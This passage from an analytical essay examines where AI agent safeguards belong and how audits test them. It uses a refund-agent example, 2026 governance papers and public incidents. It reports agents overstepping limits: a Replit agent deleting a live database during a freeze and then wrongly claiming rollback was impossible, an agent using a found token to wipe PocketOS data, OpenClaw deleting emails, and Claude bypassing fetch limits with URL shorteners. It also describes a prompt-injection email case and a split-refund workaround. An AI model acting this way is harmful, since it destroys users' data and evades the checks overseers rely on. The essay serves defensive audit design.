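Other countries had set up their own schemes by then, so vendors had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999, an international agreement called the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. Independent researchers were also finding many flaws in commercial products, and Lipner says that evaluated products evidently fared no better under attack than others. In 2014, the US scheme switched from broad evaluations of operating systems to narrow tests of particular features.

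This history is a strong argument against slow evaluations of whole systems. It is weaker evidence against the reference monitor, because most of the evaluated products belonged to classes that didn't require one. But supporters of placement audits can't cite the higher classes as a success either, because so few products reached them.

### Tracing the refund limit

A placement audit would apply the three conditions to one harm instead of a whole operating system. The steps below illustrate how this could work for the refund agent and do not come from a published standard.

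Suppose the software company has already put the $100 limit on the agent's key at the payment service. Larger refunds need the human approver's key, which the agent cannot read. The prompt still contains the rule, and the agent still has its command line.

The auditor begins by listing every route from the agent to the money. It helps to start with the payment service, because every refund needs a key or user account that the service accepts, so its list of active keys and accounts should be complete. A list of the agent's tools includes only those that somebody recorded. The auditor then works forward from the agent, noting its tools, the files it can read, and any other programs or agents it can call. The auditor lists gift cards separately because they bypass the payment service.

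For each route, the auditor records which component would block a $101 transaction and whether the agent can alter that component or the information it relies on. If only the model would block the transaction, the route has no firm limit.

The auditor then searches for credentials that bypass the refund limit. This means looking through everything the agent can read, including configuration files, logs and old backups, and comparing the results with the payment service's list of active keys. The service lists three, but the company's inventory contains only the agent's and the approver's. A developer created the third while setting up the payment service and never canceled it. That key has no refund limit, and the agent can open an old configuration file that still contains a copy.

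The auditor then makes a test copy of the system, removes the rule from the prompt and switches off any second model that reviews refunds. Replacing the agent's model with a short script that requests the refunds is even better, because the result then doesn't depend on what the model does. The script tries $100, $101 and $400 by each route, then four refunds of $100 on one order.

| Attempt | What should stop it | Result without the model-side rule |
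|---|---|---|
| $400 through the refund tool | The limit on the agent's key | Refused |
| $400 from the command line, with the agent's key | The same limit | Refused |
| $400 from the command line, with the spare key | Nothing | Paid |
| Four refunds of $100 on one order | A running total, which the service does not keep | Paid |

This takes a few dozen requests, not thousands, because the payment service applies a fixed rule.

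The test copy has to match the live system, which is hard because payment companies often issue separate keys for testing, so the spare key might not work in the copy. The auditor would have to create test keys with the same permissions as the live ones. To confirm the most important results, the auditor could buy something from the retailer and, with the company's consent, request a refund on the live service.

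The company repeats the exercise whenever someone adds a tool, creates a key or changes a permission. Software can compare the two lists of keys every night.

The other audits could easily miss the spare key. A SOC 2 auditor might test the control as the company worded it, by trying to send $101 with the agent's credential, and correctly report that the service refused. A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 may include only the keys the team knows about. An auditor who follows a control catalog could confirm that the company stores the agent's key safely, and adversarial testers who pose as customers may never reach the old file. Matching every refund against the approvals would reveal the key, but only after someone had used it. A thorough auditor of any kind might still find the key, but a placement audit requires the auditor to compare the lists.

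### Proposals from 2026

The closest thing to official support is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other national cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its scenarios, an organization adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent, gives the component broad access and checks permissions only when the system starts. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored permissions, and the attacker moves on to nearby agents that handle billing and refunds. The organization had a permission check, but the system did not run it for each request.

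The agencies recommend checking authorization at every request, setting constraints that agents cannot override, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. They also advise keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any agent or key not in it, which would catch the spare key. They want regular tests of whether an agent can bypass its safeguards. However, the guidance is for developers, vendors and operators, and it gives auditors no procedure. It also lists written "do-not-do" rules for agents alongside hard technical limits, so a reader could still choose the written rules, which are weaker.

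A 2026 article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information systems, addresses auditing more directly and distinguishes recording an action from stopping it. A monitor that logs an unapproved $400 refund and sends an alert may be working perfectly, but the refund has already been paid. The article also separates the component that decides whether an action may proceed from the one that enforces the decision. According to the article, many companies can already score risks or detect anomalies, but the workflow continues because nothing in the live path can interrupt it.

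The author, a practitioner, expects auditors to ask "whether enforcement existed at the moment of decision", but the article describes no audit in which anyone asked this. The author also concedes that most companies don't yet have the enforcement layer the article recommends.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives a detailed design for separating decisions from enforcement. A reasoning plane evaluates each step the agent proposes, based on who delegated authority to the agent and what has happened earlier in the session. Four other planes, for the network, identity, devices and data, then enforce the decision, and an action goes ahead only if every plane involved confirms it. Because the reasoning plane takes the session's history into account, a company could use it to stop a series of $100 refunds that would each pass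 on its own.

Such a design would give an auditor a clear place to look for each decision and each refusal. But Tallam has tested only the core of the decision-making software, which made decisions in millionths of a second and limited delegated authority correctly in every trial. A test of the full system with a live agent is still to come. The five planes are also a lot to verify, which conflicts with Anderson's demand for a small mechanism.

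*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful idea for writing up the results. It places one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes, covering 40 capabilities, including control over consequential actions. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence, which ranges from documentation to independent testing. A release can't rise above two stripes unless someone has shown its safety behavior in actual runs. A refund limit that appears only in a design document would therefore get credit for existing, but couldn't earn the agent a high level.

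Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public code repositories. They gave the language models acting as judges only code and documentation, so no release could exceed two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 received no level because the judges lacked files they needed. The researchers changed their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels. The scheme also grades how well someone has demonstrated a control, which is slightly different from whether the control covers every route. For example, a recorded refusal by the refund tool would be good evidence about that tool but would not show whether the control also covers the spare key.

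The 2026 publications offer advice, a prediction, a partly tested design and a trial on code that nobody ran. For evidence from real evaluations, supporters still have to rely mainly on the few Orange Book products in the top classes, which date from the 1980s and 1990s.

### Cost, access and change

Placement audits should be less expensive than Orange Book evaluations, because a refund limit is a much smaller subject than an operating system and the test requests take little work. Most of the work is in finding the routes to each harm, and it grows with the number of harms. An agent that can also change delivery addresses and read customer records needs a separate list of routes for each. A company could limit the audit to actions that would do serious damage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners already advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility,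 which would be a sensible way to choose. This would keep the cost down, but harms that looked minor would go unexamined.

Getting access is a harder problem, because the payment service belongs to another company, which is unlikely to show its code to a customer's auditor. The model's developer and the maker of the agent software may be just as reluctant, and ISACA accepts that useful intervention may be impossible when suppliers don't expose the chain of actions. Supporters can reply that much of the audit needs no inside access. The software company can list its own keys, and anyone with a key can test whether the service refuses a $101 payment. The auditor still couldn't confirm that the service applies its limit in every case, so the audit wouldn't meet Anderson's demand for complete analysis.

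In the AgentStripes trial, the level judges assigned often depended on the evidence they saw. When they judged the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 results matched, but only 11 of 22 matched when the evidence changed. An auditor with partial access should therefore mark a route as undetermined, as AgentStripes does, because a missing test could otherwise look like a pass.

Agents also change much faster than the computers of the 1980s, so a report could be out of date within weeks. This matters less for a limit at the payment service, which does not depend on the model or the prompt, the parts that companies are likely to change most often. New tools, keys and permissions do matter, and the agencies warn that some agents can start sub-agents or load new software while they run. A sub-agent would still need a key to send a refund, so a nightly comparison would catch most changes of this kind.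 It would not be enough if the agent could create payment keys itself, so the auditor should count permission to create keys as a route to the money.

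## Whether each safeguard has one right layer

An auditor who finds the refund limit in the system prompt can call it misplaced only if it belongs somewhere else. This is fairly easy to show for a cap on a single refund, because the payment service can reject any refund above it. It is harder for a rule such as "don't refund customers who are lying", because the payment service can't apply it. How much a placement audit can achieve depends on how many of an agent's rules resemble the cap.

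In most of the public incidents relevant here, someone had given an agent a clear rule in words, and the agent had enough access to break it.

### Rules that existed only as instructions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing, but Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted the live database anyway. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for development and for real customers, which Lemkin's team had not realized.

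The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback feature, but a user who trusted the agent might never have tried it.

Replit responded by separating the databases. According to its documentation, the editor now keeps using a development database after an app goes live, so later development work does not directly modify live data. This does not help enforce a code freeze. SaaStr wrote that enforcing a true freeze on Replit had been impossible, and doubted that the planned chat-only mode would change this. Lemkin's one instruction had covered two harms that need different safeguards. Separate databases protect the data, but the platform itself would have to refuse edits to the code.

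PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent ran into a credential problem on April 24, 2026, while working in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

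Crane's strongest evidence that the agent had rules is the agent's "confession", which quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Git tracks versions of code, so that rule did not literally cover a database, though Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model writes such explanations afterward. The token and the request are more informative, and Railway's account of both matches Crane's.

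The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews (2026). PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, which left its customers without their recent bookings. Railway later recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), and Information Age reports that Crane confirmed the more recent data had been recovered.

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. Volumes deleted from its dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface (API) took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the recovery window covered only dashboard deletions. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes, and Tom's Hardware read its announcement as an admission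 of some responsibility.

The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. When critics on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Whether the agent was given the token or found it makes no difference to a placement audit, because any credential an agent can read is part of its access.

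In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and TechBriefly (2026) quotes the end of her instruction as "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox before Yue connected it to the larger, real one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the deletions to the loss of her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent compresses earlier parts of a long session to make room for new text.

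The model therefore didn't have to disobey anyone, and nobody had to attack it. The weeks of good behavior were also poor evidence, because the smaller inbox may never have filled the agent's memory. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows Yue trying to stop the agent by sending it further instructions while it ran one deletion command after another. Yue finally ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes. It is unclear whether the emails were recovered.

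Read-only access to email would have been a simple way to enforce Yue's rule more firmly. An agent needs no more than that to suggest deletions, and with that access Yue's agent could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot the rule.

Moving a rule out of the prompt is not always enough, as some cases from October 2026 suggest. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behavior by its model Claude:

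- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages.

A URL shortener gives a web page a second, shorter address. If a tool checks only the address the model supplies, the short one might pass even though the page it leads to is off limits. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, Claude can't reach the form or the shortener, but the evaluations can no longer show how it behaves on live websites.

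These incidents are evidence about placement, but they don't show that an auditor had examined and passed any of the safeguards. Nobody can estimate from them how often agents break such rules, because people don't publicize the cases where an agent respects a freeze.

### More context near the model, more authority near the resource

The incidents make it tempting to put every safeguard as far from the model as possible. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain what this would cost. Drawing on a review of 89 sources, they compare six places where software could check an agent's action before it happens. Applied to the refund agent, their comparison looks roughly like this:

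| Where the check runs | What it can take into account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool and amount the model proposes | The agent may reach the tool by a path that skips the check |
| In the code that runs the agent | The task, the steps so far and any sub-agents | It covers only agents built on the same software |
| In a wrapper around the refund tool | The tool and its inputs | It misses side effects inside the tool |
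| At a gateway in front of the tools | The operation, the order and the caller's token | It may lack the task and the source of the request |
| At the sandbox or operating system | Files, programs and network connections | It can't tell a proper refund from an improper one |
| At the payment service | The payment and the operation | It often identifies only the holder of the key |

A check close to the model has plenty of context but can do little to stop an action that bypasses it. Surapani and colleagues write that the closer a check is to the resource, "the stronger the boundary, but the weaker the semantic context".

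Their main example is a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarize the week's meetings, but one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and email it. A wrapper around the email tool can detect that the recipient is outside the company, but not whether the user wanted the email sent. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token, so it must either block all outside email or let this one through.

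The code that runs the assistant is better placed to determine whether an email should be sent. If it has recorded that the user asked only for a summary, and that the instruction to send an email came from an invitation, it can block the email without recognizing the sentence as an attack. But it cannot stop an email that a sub-agent sends by another path, which only a check at the email service can do. Surapani and colleagues conclude that "no single placement both sees the workflow and controls the boundary", and recommend layering several checks.

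This is a design argument that was not tested by building six versions of an agent and attacking each one. It is still fairly convincing, because it rests mainly on what information reaches each component, which an engineer can verify. A company can change the trade-off, though, by sending context along with a request. For example, the approver's own system can sign a record of each approval, and the refund request can include that record. A payment service that supports such records can then verify the approval without reading the chat.

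The amount of context a rule needs is a good guide to where the rule belongs. The $100 limit needs an amount and perhaps an approval, so the payment service can enforce it with little loss. The rule "Do not act on requests hidden in a customer's receipt" needs the conversation history, which the payment service doesn't have.

The layered view also gives the model a role. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which training made models less likely to propose unauthorized actions, and they would use the model as a first filter. Lemkin's and Yue's instructions were reasonable, but they became dangerous because nothing else could block an action that violated them.

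### Policies on paths

A fixed limit on a credential treats a $400 refund the same way whatever happened before it, but many sensible rules depend on earlier events. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a way to write such rules down. They call the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task its path, and they define a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ).

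Here *A* is the agent, *P* is its path so far, *s* is its proposed next step, and Σ is a set of records shared by all the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. Before the step happens, a policy engine outside the agent calculates this probability and decides whether to allow the step.

A small policy for the refund agent could be:

- π = 1 if *s* is a refund above $100 and *P* contains no human approval of that refund;
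- π = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent proposes a $400 refund at the start of a conversation. The path contains no approval, so the policy returns 1 and the engine holds the refund and asks the approver. If the approver agrees, the approval becomes part of the path. When the agent proposes the same refund again, the policy returns 0 and the refund goes through.

Ordinary access control corresponds to a policy that ignores the path and depends only on the agent and the type of action it proposes. It could allow or forbid the agent to issue refunds, but could not make permission depend on an earlier approval. A prompt is not a policy in this scheme because it never blocks a step.

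Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, which should appeal to auditors. An auditor who has a record of the path, the proposed step and the shared records can recalculate the result and confirm that the engine's decision was correct.

The scheme also allows scores between 0 and 1, and these are harder to audit. For example, a policy on outgoing messages might return a higher score if the agent has read more sensitive data. The engine combines the policies' scores with the formula

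*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

so two policies that return 0.3 and 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues describe this as the probability of at least one violation, but that holds only if the violations are independent, and two policies about the same data probably aren't. An auditor could check the arithmetic and whether the engine applied the company's threshold. It would be much harder to establish that 0.65 was the right score.

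The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its authors list an affiliation with a company, Kyvvu. Its central assumption is that every action passes through the policy engine. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run its own code might call a service directly, as the refund agent could from its command line. The company running the refund agent could prevent this by giving the payment key to the engine instead of the agent. The approval rule would then use the context available near the agent, and every refund would have to go through the engine to be paid.

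### One $500 refund in five parts

*Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research firm Forrester, raises a different objection, that every access control can work as intended while the agent still produces a result the organization forbids. In one example, company policy caps each transaction at $1,000, so an agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000.

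The refund agent could do the same. Suppose a customer returns a $500 coffee machine while the human approver is at lunch. The agent sends five refunds of $100, each within the credential's limit, and the payment service accepts them all, as it did the four in the placement audit. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid would not help, because the total is $500. The path policy also returns 0 each time, since no refund is above $100. Nobody has attacked the agent, which may simply have found a way to finish its task.

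A better rule would cover the total for the order. Let *T* be the amount already refunded on the order without approval, and let *a* be the new refund:

- π = 1 if *T* + *a* is more than $100 and no human has approved the new refund;
- π = 0 otherwise.

For the first refund, *T* + *a* is 0 + 100, so the policy allows it. For the second refund, the sum is 100 + 100, so the policy blocks it. The agent has paid out $100 without approval instead of $500.

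The company still has to decide where to keep *T*. If the agent's code calculates it from the current path, the total resets to zero whenever the customer starts a new chat. A total kept in the refund tool would miss refunds made from the command line. The payment service has the full record, so it is the best place for the check if it offers per-order limits. If it doesn't, the company can put its own small service in front of the payment service and give that small service the only key the agent can use, even indirectly. The small service has to check the total and reserve the new amount in a single operation. Otherwise, it could check each of five simultaneous refunds against a total of zero.

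Forrester describes a similar remedy, in which the software ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice. This would be too strict for refunds, because a customer might return a $30 item one week and a $40 item the next. A running total allows both, though it would still send someone who returned two $60 items to the approver, which takes some of the retailer's time. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave out how often a safeguard blocks legitimate requests. An auditor should test some ordinary refunds along with the forbidden ones, since staff are likely to look for ways around a limit that keeps getting in their way.

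Whichever layer enforces the limit, the retailer has to decide whether it applies to the total for each order, each customer or each day. With a limit for each order, a customer with five $100 orders can still receive $500 without approval, which the retailer may find acceptable. An auditor can reasonably ask for the decision in writing.

The split refund is a weaker objection to access controls than it first appears, because the payment service was the right layer but enforced an incomplete rule. Forrester's other examples are harder to answer this way.

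In one case, a support agent looks up 200 customer records one at a time, with permission for each, and compiles them into a database that no employee is allowed to export. A cap on the number of records would catch the crudest version of this. But information does not add up the way money does, because a few facts that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive together. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits an agent's total use of information to what its task requires.

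In another example, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and mentions the low price and fast delivery, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The approval step works, but the manager still makes a bad decision. The refund agent might request approval for a $400 refund without mentioning that the same customer has had three others that month. The company can reduce this risk by having the approval screen take the refund history directly from the payment records, but the company cannot list in advance every fact that might matter.

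Some bad decisions break no limit. For example, an agent might refund $60 for a broken kettle without noticing that the customer's photo shows a different model from the one in the order. The agent is authorized to make that refund, so the payment service has no grounds to refuse it. Only better judgment, by the AI model or a person, would prevent it.

Forrester's examples are hypothetical, and the article gives no figures on how often such things happen. It also shows that moving control outside the agent has drawbacks. Some vendors now take planning away from the agent and let it carry out only approved steps, which Forrester says turns it into "a glorified function call". A retailer could prevent every bad refund by requiring an employee to approve each one, but then it would hardly need the agent. Forrester recommends combining controls on credentials with checks on the agent's plans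 or behavior where possible, which is close to what Surapani and colleagues propose.

### Matching harms to layers

A safeguard has a clear best layer when a component the agent cannot alter can detect the harm from the request and the component's own records. Many of the worst harms meet this condition because they involve a specific action on a specific resource. Harms that depend less on a single action need safeguards at more layers.

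| Harm | Where the firm check belongs | What it leaves to other layers |
|---|---|---|
| One refund above $100 | The payment service | A human approver for the exceptions |
| Small refunds that add up | Whatever holds the full record of refunds and controls the key | A decision about what to total |
| Deletion of a live database | The database host, through narrow credentials and delayed deletion | A backup stored elsewhere |
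| Deletion of email by an agent that should only suggest | The email service, through read-only access | Nothing, until the user wants the agent to delete |
| Private data sent out because of a hidden instruction | No single layer | The agent's code tracks where the request came from, and the email service limits recipients |
| A refund within the limit to a dishonest customer | No firm check | The model's judgment, order records and later review |

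Even a harm with a clear best layer can have more than one adequate safeguard. PocketOS would have avoided most of its trouble if the token had covered only web domains, if Railway's API had delayed the deletion, or if a recent backup had been stored elsewhere. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. A delay is especially useful against agents because it works whatever the cause of the mistake, foreseen or not. It suits data better than money, but a retailer could still hold unusual refunds for a few hours.

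For each serious harm, an auditor could fairly ask the company which component would stop the agent if the model did the worst thing it could. Surapani and colleagues include a similar question in a checklist for companies about to deploy an agent. The checklist covers whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intent, and they want test results, logs or policy files as answers, not assurances. The auditor should report a misplaced safeguard if the harm is hard to reverse, a suitable component is available and the company has relied on a prompt instead. The refund limit in the system prompt meets all three conditions.

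Harms that depend on judgment need a different requirement. It would be unfair to fail a company because no component can reliably identify a dishonest customer. The auditor could instead ask how much the agent can lose before a firm limit stops it, how often it makes mistakes on realistic cases, and who reviews a sample of its decisions. A retailer can tolerate some bad refunds at $60 each, provided that someone is counting them.

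The requirement should also reflect what the company controls. PocketOS could not have added a delay to Railway's API, so an auditor could hardly have blamed it for not having one. But the company could have kept a recent backup with another provider, and the token was in a file on its own system. When the best layer belongs to a supplier that won't provide the safeguard, the company should be able to pass by showing that something it controls would stop or undo the harm.

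## Whether passing an audit shows that a system is secure

In September 2013, auditors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, Target suffered a breach that exposed about 40 million payment cards. These facts don't show what was wrong with the audit. The standard may have left out a protection that Target needed, or the auditors may have failed to check one that the standard required. The weakness may also have been in a part of the network that the auditors had no reason to examine.

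A clean audit report on a refund agent could mislead a retailer in any of these ways, and each needs a different remedy. Rewording the standard helps only if the standard is at fault, and a more careful auditor helps little if the audit covered a different product. Most of the research on these problems is about ordinary computer systems.

### Perfect compliance with a flawed standard

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for ways an organization could be insecure even if it followed every line of a standard exactly. They examined three US standards: the rules for protecting federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075), the payment card standard (PCI DSS) and one of the security standards for the power grid (NERC CIP 007-6).

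Six researchers read the tax rules line by line, and each separately logged any phrase that could lead to an insecure result. Smaller groups did the same for the other two standards. After discarding duplicates and issues they couldn't agree on, they had 148 issues and rated 28 of them high or extremely high risk.

Four compliance experts then reviewed 49 of the issues, a selection that favored the more serious ones. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences themselves. They called 10 plausible at other organizations and rejected 3.

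The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 issues they considered in the tax and payment card standards, but only 1 of 9 in the power grid standard. The power grid standard may be better, but the expert who judged it had helped write many of the power grid standards. That expert also pointed out that other documents in the same family provide further protection.

Two of the issues closely resemble the refund agent's problems. The payment card standard applied its protections only to the part of a company's network that held card data. A company could therefore pass with no protection elsewhere, and an attacker could break into a neighboring server and try to reach the card data from there. The researchers thought such attacks would be rare but severely damaging. They later heard that the drafters of version 4 had already made the recommended change.

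The tax rules required an inventory of devices but did not require anyone to compare it with a list of authorized devices. An intruder's computer could therefore stay on the network and even be listed in the inventory as legitimate. Similarly, a company that lists its payment keys without checking which ones should exist could keep a forgotten key that has no refund limit. New York City Cyber Command, where two of the experts worked, had closed the gap itself with software that alerts staff whenever a new device joins the network.

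Other issues came from overly specific wording. One payment card rule restricted "CGI scripts", an old way of running programs on a web server, although newer applications can reach the same card data. A catalog entry that requires auditors to look for a command line could become outdated in the same way when agents get another way to run code.

All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as checklists, although NIST has insisted that such programs were never meant to be used that way. When three auditors visited the New York organization in early 2018, they went through the tax rules line by line. The organization's staff had spent about four months preparing for the visit.

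The New York experts rejected two issues because their organization already did more than the rules required, such as encrypting entire tax records. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is common. Of the 40 US security professionals surveyed, 37 said their organizations had added protections beyond what they believed the standards required, and only 10 thought compliance was enough even for baseline security. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and some respondents may have worked for organizations that followed their standards badly. Still, a compliant organization may be secure partly because of protections that the standard didn't require.

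### An online shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, studied the quarterly scans that online shops have to pass if they take card payments. In each scan, a commercial service probes the site from the internet. The researchers built a shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. A scan should have been able to find 29 of them.

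The researchers switched on every flaw and ordered a scan. They then fixed only what the service required and ordered another, to find the least they had to do to pass. They tested six services this way, two of which used the same scanning technology.

| Service | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
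| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had major flaws. Rahaman and colleagues write in their abstract that none of the six fully followed the industry's scanning rules, but they count five violators in their detailed results.

Some services missed flaws, and others found them and passed the shop anyway. Every service noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, for example, but only two made the researchers fix it. An auditor of a refund agent could likewise never learn about the command line, or could mention it in the working papers and still accept the limit in the refund tool.

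The researchers also counted the requests each service sent. Scanners 1 and 4 sent about 147,000 and found fewer flaws than Scanner 2, which sent about 64,000. Similarly, the number of attempts in an agent's test may not show how well the test finds flaws. None of the services found the planted flaws that let an attacker slip database commands into the login forms.

The researchers wrote a gentler scanner to see how real shops compared, and ran it on 1,203 websites that take card payments. It found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification on 86% of them. This is probably less serious than it sounds, partly because the researchers did not know which sites had passed a scan, though they reasonably assumed that most had, because banks require it. Much of the total also comes from one flaw, a missing check on scripts loaded from other websites, which affected 63% of the sites.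 Some more alarming flaws were rarer: 14% of the sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, 5% left a database port open to the internet, and none accepted the default database password.

The test shop experiment also provides some of the best evidence that certification helps. The researchers had to remove 22 of the shop's 29 flaws to pass Scanner 2. A shop owner who cared only about the certificate would have ended up with a much safer but still insecure shop, with seven flaws remaining.

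Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning company might make more money, since customers who fail may go elsewhere. The card industry's council tries to prevent this by testing scanning companies on its own flawed sites before approving them. It told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests so companies can't game them, and that it removes some after complaints. But four of the six services had that approval, and three of those four left at least half of the 29 flaws in place.

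### The leaked Delve reports

A scan involves a test, but an anonymous author alleged in March 2026 that hundreds of SOC 2 reports might not reflect any real testing. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes as an employee of a former client of Delve, a startup whose software prepares companies for audits. According to DeepDelver, Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance, and audit firms signed them without doing the work.

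The evidence comes from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to clients' reports. DeepDelver searched the text of 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of them. Companies that use the same product often describe their controls in the same words, which makes the repetition weaker evidence of wrongdoing. It also doesn't show that the rest of the text was the same.

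The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver says that all 259 type 2 reports contain identical tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor could not test how the company announces significant changes to key staff, because there had been none. Suppose each company had a 10% chance of such a change during the audit period, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 259 had one would be

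0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 1 in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were only 1%, the result would be about 7%. It is therefore hard to believe that auditors reached this conclusion separately for each company.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive told clients, in an email that DeepDelver reproduces, that the links led to draft reports and that the leak did not affect the validity of their audits. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that standardization is inherent in compliance frameworks. In another reply, Delve called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context.

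Standard templates would explain the repeated descriptions of controls. They explain test results less well, especially since DeepDelver says some drafts contained results before the client had described its company. But the results could have been placeholders that the auditors later replaced. The dispute therefore depends on what the auditors did between the draft and the signed report, which the drafts alone can't show.

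DeepDelver, who is anonymous, admits that their employer adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate. This admission makes the account more candid but not necessarily more reliable. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls or tests. The startup accelerator Y Combinator later cut ties with Delve, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, but that doesn't establish what the auditors did.

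In May, the AICPA followed with an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. *Reviewer Alert* (AICPA, 2026) lists the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. The Journal of Accountancy article about the alert describes a similar problem, in which different clients' reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, but it does not mention Delve. The AICPA considers such work a breach of professional standards.

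The AICPA tells peer reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. If they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timeline, they may need to examine several engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm. They then compare the reports with one another and with those from the year before. From June 1, the AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose which engagements to examine.

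This should work well against copied reports. If all of a firm's reports had the same conclusions, a reviewer could notice by comparing just two of them. It would do less about misplaced safeguards, because an audit firm could write tailored reports on five refund agents, test the refund tool in each, and never check whether any of the agents had a command line.

### Whether certified companies have fewer losses

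A fairer test of certification is whether it reduces losses, since even an imperfect audit may be worth having. Insurance claims could provide evidence. A UK insurer, for example, could compare claims from customers with and without Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification that an organization has basic technical protections.

A lower rate among certified customers would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the certificate caused it. Suppose that careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 5% chance, and that certification changes nothing. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so they make up 80% of the certified group but only 20% of the uncertified group. The claim rates would be

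- certified: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%;
- uncertified: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

The certified companies would make 57% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. An insurer could truthfully advertise that figure, and a small business might spend money on the certificate instead of better backups.

The bias can also make a useful certificate look worthless. Companies often seek certification to sell to large customers, and the companies that seek it may hold more valuable data and attract more attacks. The extra protections that Stevens and colleagues found in their 2022 survey further complicate the comparison, because certified companies may do better thanks to measures the certificate never required.

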